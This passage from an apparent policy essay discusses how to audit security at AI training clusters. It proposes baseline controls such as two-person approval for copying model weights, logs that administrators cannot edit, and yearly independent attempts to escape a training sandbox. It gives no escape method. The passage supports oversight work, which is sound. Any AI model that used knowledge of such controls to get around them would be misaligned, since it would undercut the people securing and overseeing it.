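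Some of these precautions weaken the audit, however. An escort who sits in on interviews will hear which engineer complained, and an operator who controls the auditor's computer can see what the auditor is searching for. The escort could stay while the auditor works on the machines and leave during interviews. The auditor could request whole categories of records and pick the sample afterwards, so that the request doesn't reveal the target.

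A last objection is that the criteria aren't ready, since most of the standards written for training clusters are drafts. A law that froze one of them could hold companies to outdated requirements for years. Legislators can avoid this by writing the duty into law and letting a technical body update the criteria. They could also start with controls that nobody seriously disputes, such as an up-to-date inventory of checkpoints, two-person approval for copying weights, logs that administrators can't edit, and a yearly attempt by independent testers to escape a training sandbox. Ordinary security firms could audit all of these now, with help from model evaluators on the sandbox. The harder requirements could follow as auditors and equipment become available.
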